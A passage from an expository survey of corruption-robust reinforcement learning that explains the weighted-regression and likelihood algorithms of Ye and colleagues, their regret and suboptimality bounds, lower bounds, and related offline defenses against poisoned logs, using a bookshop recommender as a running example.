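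In a Markov decision process, the layers also have to visit the same states. If a fast layer keeps leading visitors to the poetry pages and a robust layer never goes there, the robust layer cannot correct the fast layer's mistakes about poetry. The paper calls this trajectory mismatch. SUPERVISED.C solves it by sometimes switching to a more robust layer mid-episode, so that the robust layer starts from a state the faster one has reached. The data from the whole episode go to the last layer used.

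Each layer also computes an upper bound from the data of all episodes, with a larger bonus. For a state and action the learner has seen n times, layer ℓ adds 2^ℓH²/n to the usual bonus, which is enough to cover the corruption it is supposed to tolerate. The layer then uses the smaller of this bound and the one from its own data. Without the bound from all the data, a slow layer would take too long to rule out a bad action.

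SUPERVISED.C does not need to know C, but its bound is multiplicative. For S states and A actions, it is

(C + 1)·( √(SAT) + SA(C + S) ),

leaving out powers of H and logarithms. With 10 states, 10 actions and a million episodes, this is 11,000 on clean data but 132,000 if the adversary corrupts ten episodes. When some actions are clearly better than others, a sharper version replaces √(SAT) with a term that grows only logarithmically with T. In a linear Markov decision process, the bound is C√((d³ + dA)T) + C²√(dT), again without powers of H.

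The paper also describes a simpler method that adds a fixed allowance to the bonuses of a standard optimistic algorithm. In problems with few states and actions, this method tolerates up to about √(T/(SA)) corrupted episodes, or 100 in this example, without changing the order of the regret. In linear problems, however, the allowance is still multiplied by √T, a factor that uncertainty weighting removes.

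### Corruption as a change in the Bellman operator

Ye and colleagues measure false rewards and false transitions on a single scale. They assume that the rewards of an episode add up to at most 1, so all values lie between 0 and 1. The Bellman operator at step h, written Φ_h here, takes any estimate f of the values at step h + 1 and returns the values that this estimate implies one step earlier:

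(Φ_h f)(s, a) = expected value of [ reward + max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ].

With this notation, the Bellman optimality equation becomes Q\*_h = Φ_h Q\*_{h+1}. In episode t, the adversary replaces Φ_h with another operator Φ̃_{t,h}. If the learner is in state s and takes action a at step h, the corruption is

c_{t,h} = the largest value of |(Φ̃_{t,h} g)(s, a) − (Φ_h g)(s, a)| over all functions g with values between 0 and 1.

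Suppose the adversary raises the expected reward of a page by 0.05 and sends 10% of its visitors to a bestseller instead of a poetry book. The worst function g gives the bestseller the value 1 and the poetry book the value 0, so the corruption is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The definition covers every possible g because the adversary may act when the learner's estimates are very sensitive to the change.

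The budget C applies to each step separately, so for every h the corruptions c_{1,h}, …, c_{T,h} add up to at most C. Across all H steps, the total corruption can therefore reach HC. If H = 1, there are no transitions and the definition reduces to corruption of the expected rewards in a contextual bandit.

Ye and colleagues state their theorem for regret measured in the corrupted process, so the corruption budget must hold for every possible sequence of states and actions. They note that if regret is measured without corruption, the budget only needs to cover the total corruption at the states and actions the algorithm actually encountered.

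### Weighted regression from the last step to the first

Their algorithm, CR-LSVI-UCB, adds uncertainty weights to optimistic value iteration. At the start of each episode, it sets f_{H+1} = 0 and does the following for h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

1. For every past episode, it computes the target y = r + max over a′ of f_{h+1}(s′, a′), where r is the observed reward and s′ the observed next state.
2. It finds the function f̂_h in the class with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors on these targets.
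3. It computes the uncertainty b_h(s, a), using the same ratio of disagreements between models as CR-Eluder-UCB.
4. It sets f_h(s, a) = min(1, f̂_h(s, a) + β·b_h(s, a)).

The learner then chooses the action with the largest f_h at each step. After the episode, it gives the observation at step h the weight min(1, α/b_h). Within a single visit, the shop can therefore give full weight to the observation from the home page, which it knows well, and a low weight to the one from an obscure poetry page three steps later.

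A redirected transition acts as a false target in the regression at step h. It changes the target's expected value by at most c_{t,h}, and the weight limits its influence as it does for a false reward in a bandit. A radius β of about √(ln N) + αC is again enough, but N must now cover more than the function class, as explained below.

An error in f_{h+1} does not count as further corruption at step h, because the regression's target at that step is Φ_h f_{h+1}, the values that follow from the learner's current estimate, rather than the true values Q\*_h. If f_{h+1} is too high for the series page, then Φ_h f_{h+1} is also too high for the pages that lead there, and the regression should reproduce that overestimate. Optimism only requires that f_{h+1} not be too low. Corruption at one step therefore does not multiply as the algorithm works backwards.

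### Completeness

This argument requires the function class at step h to contain Φ_h f_{h+1}. Otherwise, no function in the class is the correct answer to the regression, even on clean data. This condition is called completeness. Ye and colleagues assume a strong form of it, in which the class contains Φ_h g for every function g with values between 0 and 1.

A linear Markov decision process satisfies the condition automatically. Its expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features, so the expected value of any g at the next state is linear too. The condition is demanding for a neural network, which must be able to represent not only the true Q-function but also the result of looking one step ahead from any function, including functions the algorithm would never produce.

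### When the bonuses are too complex

In a bandit, the regression targets are observed rewards, which do not depend on the learner's later estimates. In CR-LSVI-UCB, the targets contain f_{h+1}, which the learner has fitted to data from the same past episodes. The difference between a target and its expected value therefore no longer averages out to zero in the way standard noise inequalities require.

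The usual solution is to prove that the regression works for every f_{h+1} that the algorithm could produce. This requires a cover of all these functions, each of which is the sum of a fitted function and a bonus. The covering number in the bound, N_T, is therefore the product of the covering numbers of the function class at step h, the function class at step h + 1 and the class of possible bonuses.

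The third number can be very large, because each bonus is the solution of an optimization problem that depends on up to T past observations and their weights. If its logarithm were of order T, the first term of the regret bound would also be of order T. The main theorem of Ye and colleagues therefore assumes a class of bonuses with a moderate covering number, and they show how to obtain such a class in two cases.

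If the functions are linear in d features, a d × d matrix summarizes the data used in the bonus, so the logarithm of the covering number is about d², however long the learner runs. For general classes, the learner can compute the bonus from a small sample of past observations. It keeps each observation with a probability that depends on its sensitivity, which is the largest share of the total disagreement between two models that can come from that observation alone. With high probability, the exact bonus is at most √2 times the approximate one. The logarithm of the covering number is then about the product of the eluder dimension of one step, the log-covering number of the function class, and the log-covering number of the set of states and actions. The last factor must also be assumed finite, and it can be large if states are images or long browsing histories.

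### The regret bound

When optimism holds, the regret in an episode, apart from corruption, is at most the amount by which f_1 overestimates the value of the learner's policy. This amount is the sum over the H steps of the expected difference between f_h and Φ_h f_{h+1} at the states the learner visits. Each difference is at most 2β·b_h plus the corruption at that step, so the remaining task is to add up the T·H bonuses.

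As in the bandit proofs, the observations with full weight contribute about β√(TH·dim) and the others about β·dim/α. Here dim is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the H function classes. With α = √(ln N_T)/C, the regret is

Õ( √(T·H·dim·ln N_T) + C·dim ).

In a linear Markov decision process, dim is about Hd and ln N_T is about d², which gives

Õ( √(T·H²·d³) + C·H·d ).

The first term is the same as for LSVI-UCB on clean data. The benchmark √(d³H⁴T) from the introduction to that algorithm is larger by a factor of H only because it allows a reward of up to 1 at every step. Covering the bonuses adds a factor of √d, since ln N_T would otherwise be about d.

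With d = 10, H = 5 and a million episodes, the first term is about 158,000 and the second is 50C, ignoring constants and logarithms. Corruption therefore dominates only when C exceeds √(dT), or about 3,200 per step. The guarantee holds against a strong adversary, but the learner must know C or guess an upper bound, as with CW-OFUL.

### A method that covers more problems

Before CR-LSVI-UCB, Wei and colleagues had combined COBE, their method for an unknown budget, with an algorithm called GOLF. GOLF keeps every candidate value function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on past data, and acts on the one with the highest value in the initial state. COBE + GOLF works for problems with a low Bellman eluder dimension, which counts surprises only in the errors f_h − Φ_h f_{h+1}, not in all differences between functions. These include all problems with a low eluder dimension and some others,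 so Ye and colleagues do not claim to supersede COBE + GOLF.

The regret of COBE + GOLF is of order √T + C_sq,∞, ignoring other factors. This squared measure equals C_∞ when the adversary spreads its corruption evenly, but can be as large as √(C_∞T) when the corruption is concentrated. The method also assumes a weak adversary, and there is no known efficient way to carry out GOLF's optimistic choice in general.

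COBE + GOLF does not need to know the corruption budget. But for every corruption level up to √T, CR-LSVI-UCB with a budget guess of √T has regret of order √T, while the worst case for COBE + GOLF is √(C_∞T). Although GOLF covers more problems, COBE + GOLF therefore has no advantage on those that both methods cover unless the corruption exceeds √T or is spread evenly.

### Learning the transition probabilities

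CR-LSVI-UCB is a model-free method: it estimates values without estimating where each action leads. A model-based method learns the transition probabilities and then computes a policy from them. In their 2024 paper, Ye and colleagues adapt uncertainty weighting to this approach with an algorithm called CR-OMLE, for corruption-robust optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The learner has a finite class 𝓜 of candidate models and knows the rewards. In each episode, it does the following:

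1. Among the models that are still plausible, it picks the one that promises the highest value from the initial state, and follows that model's best policy.
2. It computes the uncertainty of each observed state and action, and gives the observation the weight min(1, α/uncertainty).
3. It finds the model M̄ with the largest weighted log-likelihood, the sum over past observations of w·ln P_M(s′ | s, a). This is the model that makes the observed next states most probable, after weighting.
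4. It keeps every model whose weighted log-likelihood is within β² of that of M̄ at each step h.

The uncertainty is again a ratio of disagreements, but the models now predict probabilities instead of single numbers. The algorithm measures how much two models disagree by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose one model predicts that a visitor will buy, browse or leave with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and another predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The total variation between them is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

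The uncertainty of a pair (s, a) is the largest value, over all plausible models M, of

TV(P_M, P_M̄ at (s, a)) / √( λ + weighted sum of TV(P_M, P_M̄)² over past observations ).

Suppose a model differs from M̄ by 0.05 at each of 40 past observations, all of which have full weight, and by 0.6 on a page the shop has rarely shown. With λ = 1, the ratio is 0.6/√(1 + 40 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.57. If α is 0.1 and no other model gives a larger ratio, the next observation of that page gets a weight of about 0.17.

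Unlike CR-LSVI-UCB, model-based learning requires only that the true model is in the class, not completeness. It also doesn't require covering a class of bonuses, because the observed next states don't depend on the learner's value estimates.

### Why the argument for least squares does not carry over

In weighted least squares, a corrupted reward affects the fit through the product of the corruption, the weight, and the gap between the fitted and true functions. The weights keep the product of the last two factors small. In maximum likelihood estimation, a corrupted observation affects the fit through the logarithm of a probability ratio, which can be large even when the total variation distance between the distributions is tiny.

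Suppose the true probability of reaching the error page is 0.1%, and a rival model assigns it 0.0001% but otherwise makes almost the same predictions. The total variation distance between the two models is about 0.001, so the uncertainty is low and the observation gets full weight. If the adversary sends one visitor to the error page, that changes the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. In clean data, only about one visit in a thousand would reach the error page, but the adversary can send visitors there at any time.

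Ye and colleagues solve the problem by measuring corruption relative to the true probabilities. If the adversary changes the transition probabilities at the chosen state and action from P to P̃, the corruption is

c = the largest value of |P̃(s′)/P(s′) − 1| over all next states s′ that are possible under P.

The budget C again limits the total corruption over episodes at each step. Corruption of size c can now shift the expected log-likelihood by at most c times the average size of the log-ratio under the true probabilities. In the example, the error page adds only 0.001 × 6.9 = 0.0069 to this average because it is rare. If no model's probabilities differ from the true ones by more than a factor of B, the average is at most of order ln B times the total variation. Corruption is then multiplied by a measure of disagreement that the weights can control, as in least squares.

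The regret of CR-OMLE is

Õ( H·ln B·√(T·dim·ln|𝓜|) + C·H·dim ),

where |𝓜| is the number of models and dim is the eluder dimension for a single step, measured by total variation. In a linear Markov decision process, dim is about d and the corruption term is CHd, the same as for CR-LSVI-UCB. Computation is harder, because the learner must search all the models for the most optimistic one. Ye and colleagues suggest replacing this search with a bonus in practice, but they do not develop such an algorithm.

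### A lower bound of order HdC

Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order HdC in general, even if it knows the budget. In terms of the bookshop, their example works as follows:

1. The visitor starts on a waiting page. At each step, an offer page opens with probability 1/H, whatever the shop does.
2. On the offer page, the shop chooses one of d offers. One of them leads to a purchase with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. The right offer is different at each step h, and the shop has to learn each one separately.
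3. Whenever the shop chooses the right offer, the adversary lowers the probability of a purchase to 1/4. The probability that the visitor leaves rises from 1/4 to 3/4, three times its true value, so the corruption is 2.

The problem consists of about H separate bandits, each with d actions and its own budget of C. In each one, the adversary can hide the right offer until the shop has chosen it about C/2 times. As in the hidden-book example for linear bandits, the shop cannot know which offer to keep choosing, so it loses an amount of order dC. Summed over the steps, the regret is at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64, provided that T is at least of order dCH + H². This lower bound has the same order as CHd but a much smaller constant. With d = 10, H = 20 and C = 1,000, the bound is about 2,500, while CHd is 200,000.

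The same example applies to CR-LSVI-UCB. Each of the adversary's interventions has size 1/2 instead of 2 when measured as a change in the Bellman operator, so the same budget allows four times as many. The algorithm's corruption term in linear problems therefore also has the best possible order.

The factor H comes partly from how the papers count corruption. The adversary in the example applies corruption C at almost every step, or about HC in total, so each unit of corruption adds about d to the learner's loss, as in a linear bandit. If the adversary instead applied corruption C at only one step, the corruption term in the upper bounds would still be CHd, but the example would force a loss of only order dC.

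### How restrictive are the assumptions of CR-OMLE?

The corruption terms of CR-LSVI-UCB and CR-OMLE look the same, but C can be much larger for CR-OMLE under the same attack. The table compares the two measures of corruption for changes to a single transition.

| Change to one transition | Change in the Bellman operator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the probability of leaving from 20% to 40% | 0.2 | 1 |
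| Force an exit that has a probability of 20% | 0.8 | 4 |
| Force an error page that has a probability of 0.1% | 0.999 | 999 |
| Force a page that the clean site never leads to | 1 | Not allowed |

If the publisher forces 50 visitors onto the rare error page at the same step, the budget is about 50 by the first measure and 50,000 by the second. With d = 10 and H = 5, the corruption term is 2,500 for CR-LSVI-UCB and 2.5 million for CR-OMLE. A million visits, each worth at most 1, can yield a total reward of at most a million, so CR-OMLE has no useful guarantee here. It is much better suited to an adversary that shifts common outcomes than to one that produces rare ones.

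The restriction in the last row of the table excludes attacks such as a hacked browser that sends visitors to a phishing page the shop's own links never reach. This restriction is less severe than it seems, because the bound B already requires every candidate model to allow the same next states as the true one. A learner could therefore recognize an impossible transition as false and discard it, although the theorem does not cover a learner that does so.

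The bound B on probability ratios is harder to satisfy. The regret depends on B only through its logarithm, so a ratio of 1,000 contributes a factor of about 7. But if an action always leads left under one model and always leads right under another, the ratio is infinite. The assumption therefore rules out learning an unknown deterministic environment, such as a maze. Mixing a little randomness into every model would make B finite, but then the class would no longer contain the true model exactly.

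CR-OMLE also assumes that the learner knows the rewards. Ye and colleagues make this assumption to simplify the analysis, but it means that the theorem doesn't cover false clicks. The assumption would fit a shop that knows how often visitors click on each page and only has to learn where they go next. Most recommenders have to learn both, and only CR-LSVI-UCB covers both kinds of corruption in that case.

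## Can a good policy be learned from a fixed, corrupted dataset?

Uncertainty weights also work on a fixed dataset, but they are harder to compute. CR-LSVI-UCB sets its weights one at a time, each from earlier observations. Offline, all the data are available from the start, so each observation's weight depends on the weights of all the others. The learner also cannot keep showing a book it is uncertain about until the adversary runs out of budget, as an online bookshop can.

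The learner could go through the log in order and set the weights as if the visits were just arriving. This would still limit the damage from corruption, but it would give early records low weights only because they come first. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the first of 99 crime novels would get a weight of 0.1, and all 99 together would count as only about 34 observations.

### Computing all the weights together

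Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, use a procedure called uncertainty weight iteration:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1.
2. Compute the uncertainty of each observation from the whole dataset, using the current weights.
3. Set each weight to min(1, α/uncertainty).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weight falls by more than half in a single round.

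In the earlier example with two features, 99 crime novels, 3 poetry books, λ = 1 and α = 0.1, each crime novel has an uncertainty of 1/√100 = 0.1 and keeps its full weight throughout. The table shows how the weight of each poetry book changes.

| Round | Weight before | Matrix entry for poetry | Uncertainty | Weight after | Weight falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 5 |
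| 2 | 0.200 | 1 + 3 × 0.200 = 1.6 | 0.79 | 0.126 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 1 + 3 × 0.126 = 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.117 | 1.08 |

The procedure stops after round 2 with a weight of 0.126, though further rounds would lower it to about 0.116. One false click on a poetry book now shifts the estimate by 0.126/1.38 ≈ 0.09, compared with 0.25 in ordinary regression.

The weights can only fall, because lower weights raise the uncertainties, which lowers the weights further. They cannot fall to zero, because the uncertainty is at most 1/√λ when all values lie between 0 and 1. The weights therefore converge, which Ye and colleagues use to prove that the procedure eventually stops.

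The iteration also stops quickly. If no weight falls by more than a factor of r in one round, the uncertainties rise by at most a factor of √r, so no weight falls by more than a factor of √r in the next round. After an initial drop by a factor of 1,000, later drops are by factors of at most 32, 5.6, 2.4 and 1.5, so five rounds are enough.

When the procedure stops, each weight is at most twice the value that step 3 would give it next. The product of weight and uncertainty is therefore at most 2α. In the example it is 0.126 × 0.85 ≈ 0.108, slightly above α. Corruption can then add about 2αC to the confidence radius instead of αC, which changes only the constants in the bound.

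### Weighted regression with a penalty

CR-PEVI, the offline algorithm of Ye and colleagues, works backwards from the last step like CR-LSVI-UCB, with two changes. At each step h, it computes the weights of all n observations together by uncertainty weight iteration, which requires only the recorded states and actions. It also subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty instead of adding it:

f_h(s, a) = max(0, f̂_h(s, a) − β_h·b_h(s, a)).

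Here f̂_h is the result of the weighted regression and b_h is the uncertainty. The policy chooses the action with the largest f_h.

The algorithm needs the same strong completeness condition as CR-LSVI-UCB and the same complexity limit, which now applies to penalties instead of bonuses. The total reward of a visit is again at most 1.

The penalty is at least as large as the possible error of f̂_h, so f_1 never overstates what the learned policy will earn. The policy can therefore be worse than the optimal one only if the penalties make the optimal policy's actions look too bad. This gives

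suboptimality ≤ 2 · sum over h of β_h · (expected b_h at the states and actions the optimal policy visits).

Uncertainty about books that the optimal policy never recommends does not appear in this bound.

### What the log has to cover

Let w_h(s, a) = min(1, α/b_h(s, a)) be the weight that a state and action would receive. Ye and colleagues measure how well the log covers the optimal policy with a coefficient K, which is n times the expected value of w_h·b_h² under the optimal policy, at the step where this is largest. If all weights are 1 and the learner treats every page separately, n·b_h² is about one over the page's share of the records for its step. If that share is 2% for every page on the optimal policy's route, K is about 50.

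For states and actions with full weight, the expected uncertainty is at most √(K/n). For the others, w·b = α, so b = w·b²/α and the expected uncertainty is at most K/(nα), as in the analysis of CW-OFUL. With α = H√(ln N)/C, the suboptimality is

Õ( H√(K·ln N/n) + C·K/n ).

Here C is the total corruption over all steps. In the theorems for CR-LSVI-UCB and CR-OMLE, C limits the corruption at each step separately, so corruption of 1,000 at each of five steps means C = 1,000 in those theorems and C = 5,000 here.

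For ordinary regression with a radius widened to allow for corruption, the corruption term would be about √(HCK/n). With H = 5, C = 1,000, K = 50 and n = 1 million visits, this is 0.5, compared with 0.05 for CR-PEVI if K is the same.

But K depends on the weights as well as on the log. Low weights raise the uncertainty in the surrounding region, which can make K larger than it would be in ordinary regression. To obtain a bound without the weights, Ye and colleagues add a condition that they call a well-explored dataset. For some constant ξ > 0 and any two functions f and g in the class, it requires

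average of (f − g)² over the log ≥ ξ · (largest value of |f − g| anywhere)².

In a linear model, ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the log, and it cannot exceed 1/d when feature vectors have length at most 1. In the example with 102 books, ξ is 3/102 ≈ 0.03, although the largest possible value is 0.5. If the log contains no poetry, ξ is zero, even if the optimal policy never recommends poetry. Requiring the log to cover the optimal policy is much weaker than requiring ξ to be positive.

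Under the stronger condition, K is at most 1/ξ and the bound becomes

Õ( H√(ln N/(ξn)) + C/(ξn) ).

In a linear Markov decision process with the best possible coverage, ξ is about 1/d and ln N is about d², which gives

Õ( H·d^{3/2}/√n + dC/n ).

For d = 10, H = 5, C = 5,000 and a million visits, the two terms are about 0.16 and 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corruption term becomes the larger of the two once C exceeds H√(dn), or about 15,800.

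This last result does not depend on the weights. In a well-explored log, no observation has an uncertainty above 1/√(ξn), even in ordinary regression. The corruption at step h, C_h, then adds at most about C_h/√(ξn) to the radius. Multiplying by the uncertainty and summing over the steps gives C/(ξn) again. Ye and colleagues' proof shows that CR-PEVI gives every observation full weight when C is at most H√(ξn·ln N), which is about 15,800 in this example. The weights are therefore most useful when the log covers the optimal policy well but other policies poorly, in which case only the bound with K applies.

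### No learner can avoid the corruption term

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of Ω(C/(ξn)), which is Ω(dC/n) in the linear case with the best possible coverage. Suppose a log contains 10,000 visits and shows each of ten books 1,000 times. One crime novel has a click rate of 5%, and the log shows no clicks on a certain poetry book. With a budget of 100, there are two possible explanations:

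- Nobody likes the poetry book, and the log is clean.
- The poetry book has a click rate of 10%, and the adversary has deleted all 100 clicks.

The learner receives the same log in both cases. Recommending the crime novel loses 0.05 per visit in the second case, and recommending the poetry book loses the same amount in the first. With d = 10, dC/n is 0.1, so the unavoidable loss is half of dC/n.

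Choosing a better mix of books for the log would not help, because the adversary can target the rarest book, as in the hidden-book example for online bandits. Statisticians can keep the error from corruption independent of the dimension when they estimate a single average, but a log mixes d separate estimation problems, and the adversary can focus its attack on one of them.

### Learning transition probabilities from a log

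The model-based algorithm CR-OMLE has an offline counterpart, CR-PMLE, which Ye and colleagues introduced in the same 2024 paper. CR-PMLE uses the same weighted likelihood but computes the weights with uncertainty weight iteration. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all plausible models. As with CR-OMLE, the learner must know the rewards and the bound B on probability ratios.

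The main bound requires uniform coverage. For any two models, the average squared total variation between their predictions over the log must be at least ξ times the square of their largest total variation anywhere. If two models disagree about only one page and that page makes up 0.1% of the log, ξ can be at most 0.001. Under this condition, the suboptimality is

Õ( H·ln B·√(ln|𝓜|/(ξn)) + CH/(ξn) ).

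Here C bounds the corruption at each step separately, so the corruption term includes a factor of H. The online regret bound of CR-OMLE, divided by the number of episodes, has the same form, with the eluder dimension in place of 1/ξ. The coverage of the log limits the offline learner, but an online learner can explore, so its performance is limited by the complexity of the model class instead.

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of Ω(C/(ξn)), which is a factor of H below the upper bound. They believe this gap arises because ξ is itself of order 1/H in the example used to prove the lower bound. When the dataset covers only the optimal policy, CR-PMLE has a bound with a coefficient similar to K.

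### When the adversary edits the finished log

CR-PEVI and CR-PMLE assume that corruption happens during data collection, so the recorded states and actions are the ones that actually occurred, even if a redirect led to them.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary that can inspect the completed log and replace any fraction ε of the records with records of its choice, including the states and actions. Uncertainty weights do not protect the learner here because it computes them from states and actions that may be forged. If the adversary adds 1,000 fake clicks on poetry to the three genuine records, the uncertainty of poetry falls from 0.5 to about 0.03, and every fake click gets full weight.

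The defense of Zhang and colleagues also works backwards from step H, but it replaces least squares with a robust regression method from statistics. It splits the log into H parts and uses one for each step. The value estimate for the next step is then independent of the data in the current regression, which removes the need to cover a class of bonuses. Their results depend on coverage:

- If the clean data cover every direction with constant ξ, the corruption term is of order H³ε/ξ. The algorithm needs no penalty and does not have to know ε.
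- If they cover only the policy the learner wants to match, the term is of order H²d√(κε). The algorithm then needs a penalty and must know ε. For separate pages, κ is the largest ratio between how often that policy visits a page and how often the log does.

These bounds assume an expected reward of up to 1 per step, so a policy's expected total reward is at most H. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of Ω(dHε). More data does not reduce the loss, because the number of forged records grows with the dataset.

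Ye and colleagues contrast their linear rate in C with the √ε rate of Zhang and colleagues, but the two rates apply to different problems. The adversary in Ye and colleagues' setting cannot forge states and actions, and C measures the size of the changes, whereas ε counts altered records. The coverage conditions also differ. Ye and colleagues need a well-explored dataset for the term dC/n. Zhang and colleagues also have a linear rate when the data cover every direction, and their √ε rate appears only under a weaker coverage condition.

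Zhang and colleagues say the square root comes from their penalty. If a book makes up a share ν of the log, forged records can shift its average by up to about ε/ν, while their penalty is about √(ε/ν). With ε = 1% and ν = 10%, the penalty is 0.32, but the average can shift by only 0.1. For linear models, however, a penalty modeled on ε/ν can be far too large when some directions have little data. In a simulation with a million records and three features, neither penalty was tight across all levels of coverage.

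An adversary that can replace records can delete those that covered a good policy. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) therefore distinguishes coverage in the clean data from coverage in the corrupted data. Even in the hardest case, where only the clean data have the minimal coverage, its error bound has the best possible order in ε under mild structural assumptions.

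A certified defense provides another kind of guarantee, a limit on how much poisoned records can reduce the reward of a policy trained in a particular way. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) derives such limits from differential privacy, which restricts the influence of individual records on the result of training. In the paper's experiments, the method guaranteed that performance would drop by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with up to 0.008% of the data in earlier work. The guarantee doesn't establish how close the policy is to the best one.

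### More features than visits

All the linear bounds above become useless when there are more features than trajectories. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, consider this case and assume that only s of the d features matter and that the learner does not know which. An adversary may arbitrarily alter a fraction ε of the trajectories.

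If the dataset covers every direction, the bound for backward regression with a sparse and robust estimator has a corruption term of order H³s√ε/ξ. The rest of the bound depends on d only logarithmically.

If the log covers only the optimal policy, the learner needs a penalty, and the usual kind can be far too large because it must allow for every possible set of relevant features separately for each state and action. Suppose each book has exactly one of 1,000 traits, all equally common in the log and under the optimal policy. For any fixed set of 8 traits, the squared uncertainty from those traits, times n, averages about 8. But each book's trait belongs to some set of 8, so a penalty that allows for all sets uses a value of about 1,000 for every book. The penalty therefore depends on d again, even though few traits matter. In the example that Tran and colleagues give, the two values differ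 only by about a factor of two.

Their solution is an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The critic searches the sparse models compatible with the data for the one that gives the current policy the lowest value from the initial state. The actor then shifts the policy towards actions that do well in that model. Because the policy is fixed during evaluation, the estimate has to be pessimistic only about the policy's overall value, not about every state and action.

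The corruption term is H³√(κsε) if the regression searches through all sets of features, which is impractical for large d. With a fast regression method, it is H³√(κs)·ε^{1/4}. For H = 1, κ = 2, s = 4 and ε = 0.01%, the two terms are about 0.03 and 0.28. Even with the fast method, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the critic's search over sparse models.

The table compares the corruption terms, omitting constants and logarithms. The bounds for Ye and colleagues' methods apply when the total reward per visit is at most 1, while the other bounds allow a reward of up to 1 per step.

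| Method | What the adversary may change | Coverage | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, CR-PEVI | Rewards and next states during collection, C in total | Optimal policy | C·K/n |
| Ye and colleagues, CR-PEVI | Same | Every direction | C/(ξn) |
| Ye and colleagues, CR-PMLE | Next states during collection, C per step | Every direction | CH/(ξn) |
| Zhang and colleagues | A fraction ε of finished records | Policy to be matched | H²d√(κε) |
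| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Every direction | H³ε/ξ |
| Tran and colleagues, slow regression | A fraction ε of finished trajectories | Optimal policy | H³√(κsε) |
| Tran and colleagues | Same | Every direction | H³s√ε/ξ |

### Why the learner has to know the budget

CR-PEVI needs C to set α and β. Zhang and colleagues prove that some such knowledge is necessary when the log does not cover every direction. Suppose a site logs 10,000 visits, showing a poetry book in 100 of them and a crime novel in the other 9,900. Every visitor shown the poetry book clicked on it, and half of those shown the crime novel clicked on that. The log could be clean, with the poetry book the better choice, but it would look the same if an adversary had forged 1% of the records and nobody actually clicked on the poetry book.

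An algorithm that learns the best policy from clean logs must choose the poetry book here, and in the corrupted case it then loses 0.5 per visit. A longer log with the same proportions would not help. The log covers the better book in both cases, though with few visits if that is the poetry book. A shop learning online could show the poetry book to a few hundred more visitors, which would exhaust a corruption budget of 100.

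The learner can still guess a budget. Ye and colleagues suggest a threshold α of order 1/√n, which corresponds to a guess of about √n, much like the guess of √T for CW-OFUL. In the example, √n is 100, so the learner would allow for every click on the poetry book being false and choose the crime novel. This choice is safe, but it loses 0.5 per visit if the log is clean. The guess does not affect the order of the bound when coverage is good, but coverage is poor here because the poetry book makes up only 1% of the log.

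Ye and colleagues instead tune α in their experiments. They consider this straightforward because their trajectories are independent draws from the same distribution. But tuning requires a reliable way to compare the policies that different values of α produce. In a simulator, researchers can run each policy and measure its reward. A shop that cannot experiment might set aside half of its log for the comparison, but that half would contain about 50 of the false poetry clicks. The poetry book would score 100% on that half and the crime novel 50%, so the shop would choose a value of α that gives the false clicks too much weight. The shop needs some records it knows to be genuine, or a small trial with real visitors.

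COBE handles an unknown budget online, but it cannot replace such a trial because it compares base learners by the rewards they earn in new rounds. Ye and colleagues leave designing an offline algorithm for an unknown corruption level as an open problem.

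## Does weighting help neural networks in experiments?

The offline algorithm CR-PEVI searches for disagreeing models, which is impractical with neural networks, so in their experiments Ye and colleagues instead measured the disagreement among ten networks. Their practical algorithm, UWMSG, adds weights to MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), an existing offline method that already trains such a group of networks, or ensemble.

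### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Each of the ten networks estimates the Q-function. A separate policy network learns to choose actions with a high value of the average of the ten estimates minus a multiple of their standard deviation. MSG weights all observations equally when training the ten networks, while UWMSG gives less weight to observations for which the networks' estimates differ more.

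An ensemble's estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ye and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normal noise of standard deviation 1, the spread of the plausible predictions for x equals the uncertainty ‖x‖_{Σ⁻¹}, but their proof does not cover neural networks.

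UWMSG also departs from CR-PEVI in several other ways:

- UWMSG does only one round of uncertainty weight iteration, because Ye and colleagues found it cumbersome to combine the full procedure with an ensemble.
- CR-PEVI's weights depend only on the recorded states and actions. The ten networks also learn from the recorded rewards and next states, so a false reward can influence its own weight.
- The proved weight is min(1, α/uncertainty). According to the paper's implementation details, UWMSG divides each squared error by σ², where σ is μ times the standard deviation, limited to between 1 and 10. The weight therefore falls with the square of the disagreement. With μ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 8, it is 1/16, compared with 1/4 under the proved rule with α = 2.
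- Ye and colleagues chose μ from five values, separately for each task and attack, instead of deriving it from the corruption budget.
- CR-PEVI subtracts its penalty at every step of the backward calculation, so uncertainty about later states also lowers the values of earlier ones. UWMSG applies the penalty only when it trains the policy.
- CR-PEVI solves one regression per step. UWMSG trains the same networks for all steps, with three million gradient updates towards targets that change as the networks learn.

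### The 2023 experiment

Ye and colleagues tested UWMSG on logs from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The tasks were to make three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, move forward. The attacks changed between 10% and 30% of the records, picked at random:

- The random reward attack replaced the reward with a random number between −30 and 30.
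- The random dynamics attack added noise to the recorded next state.
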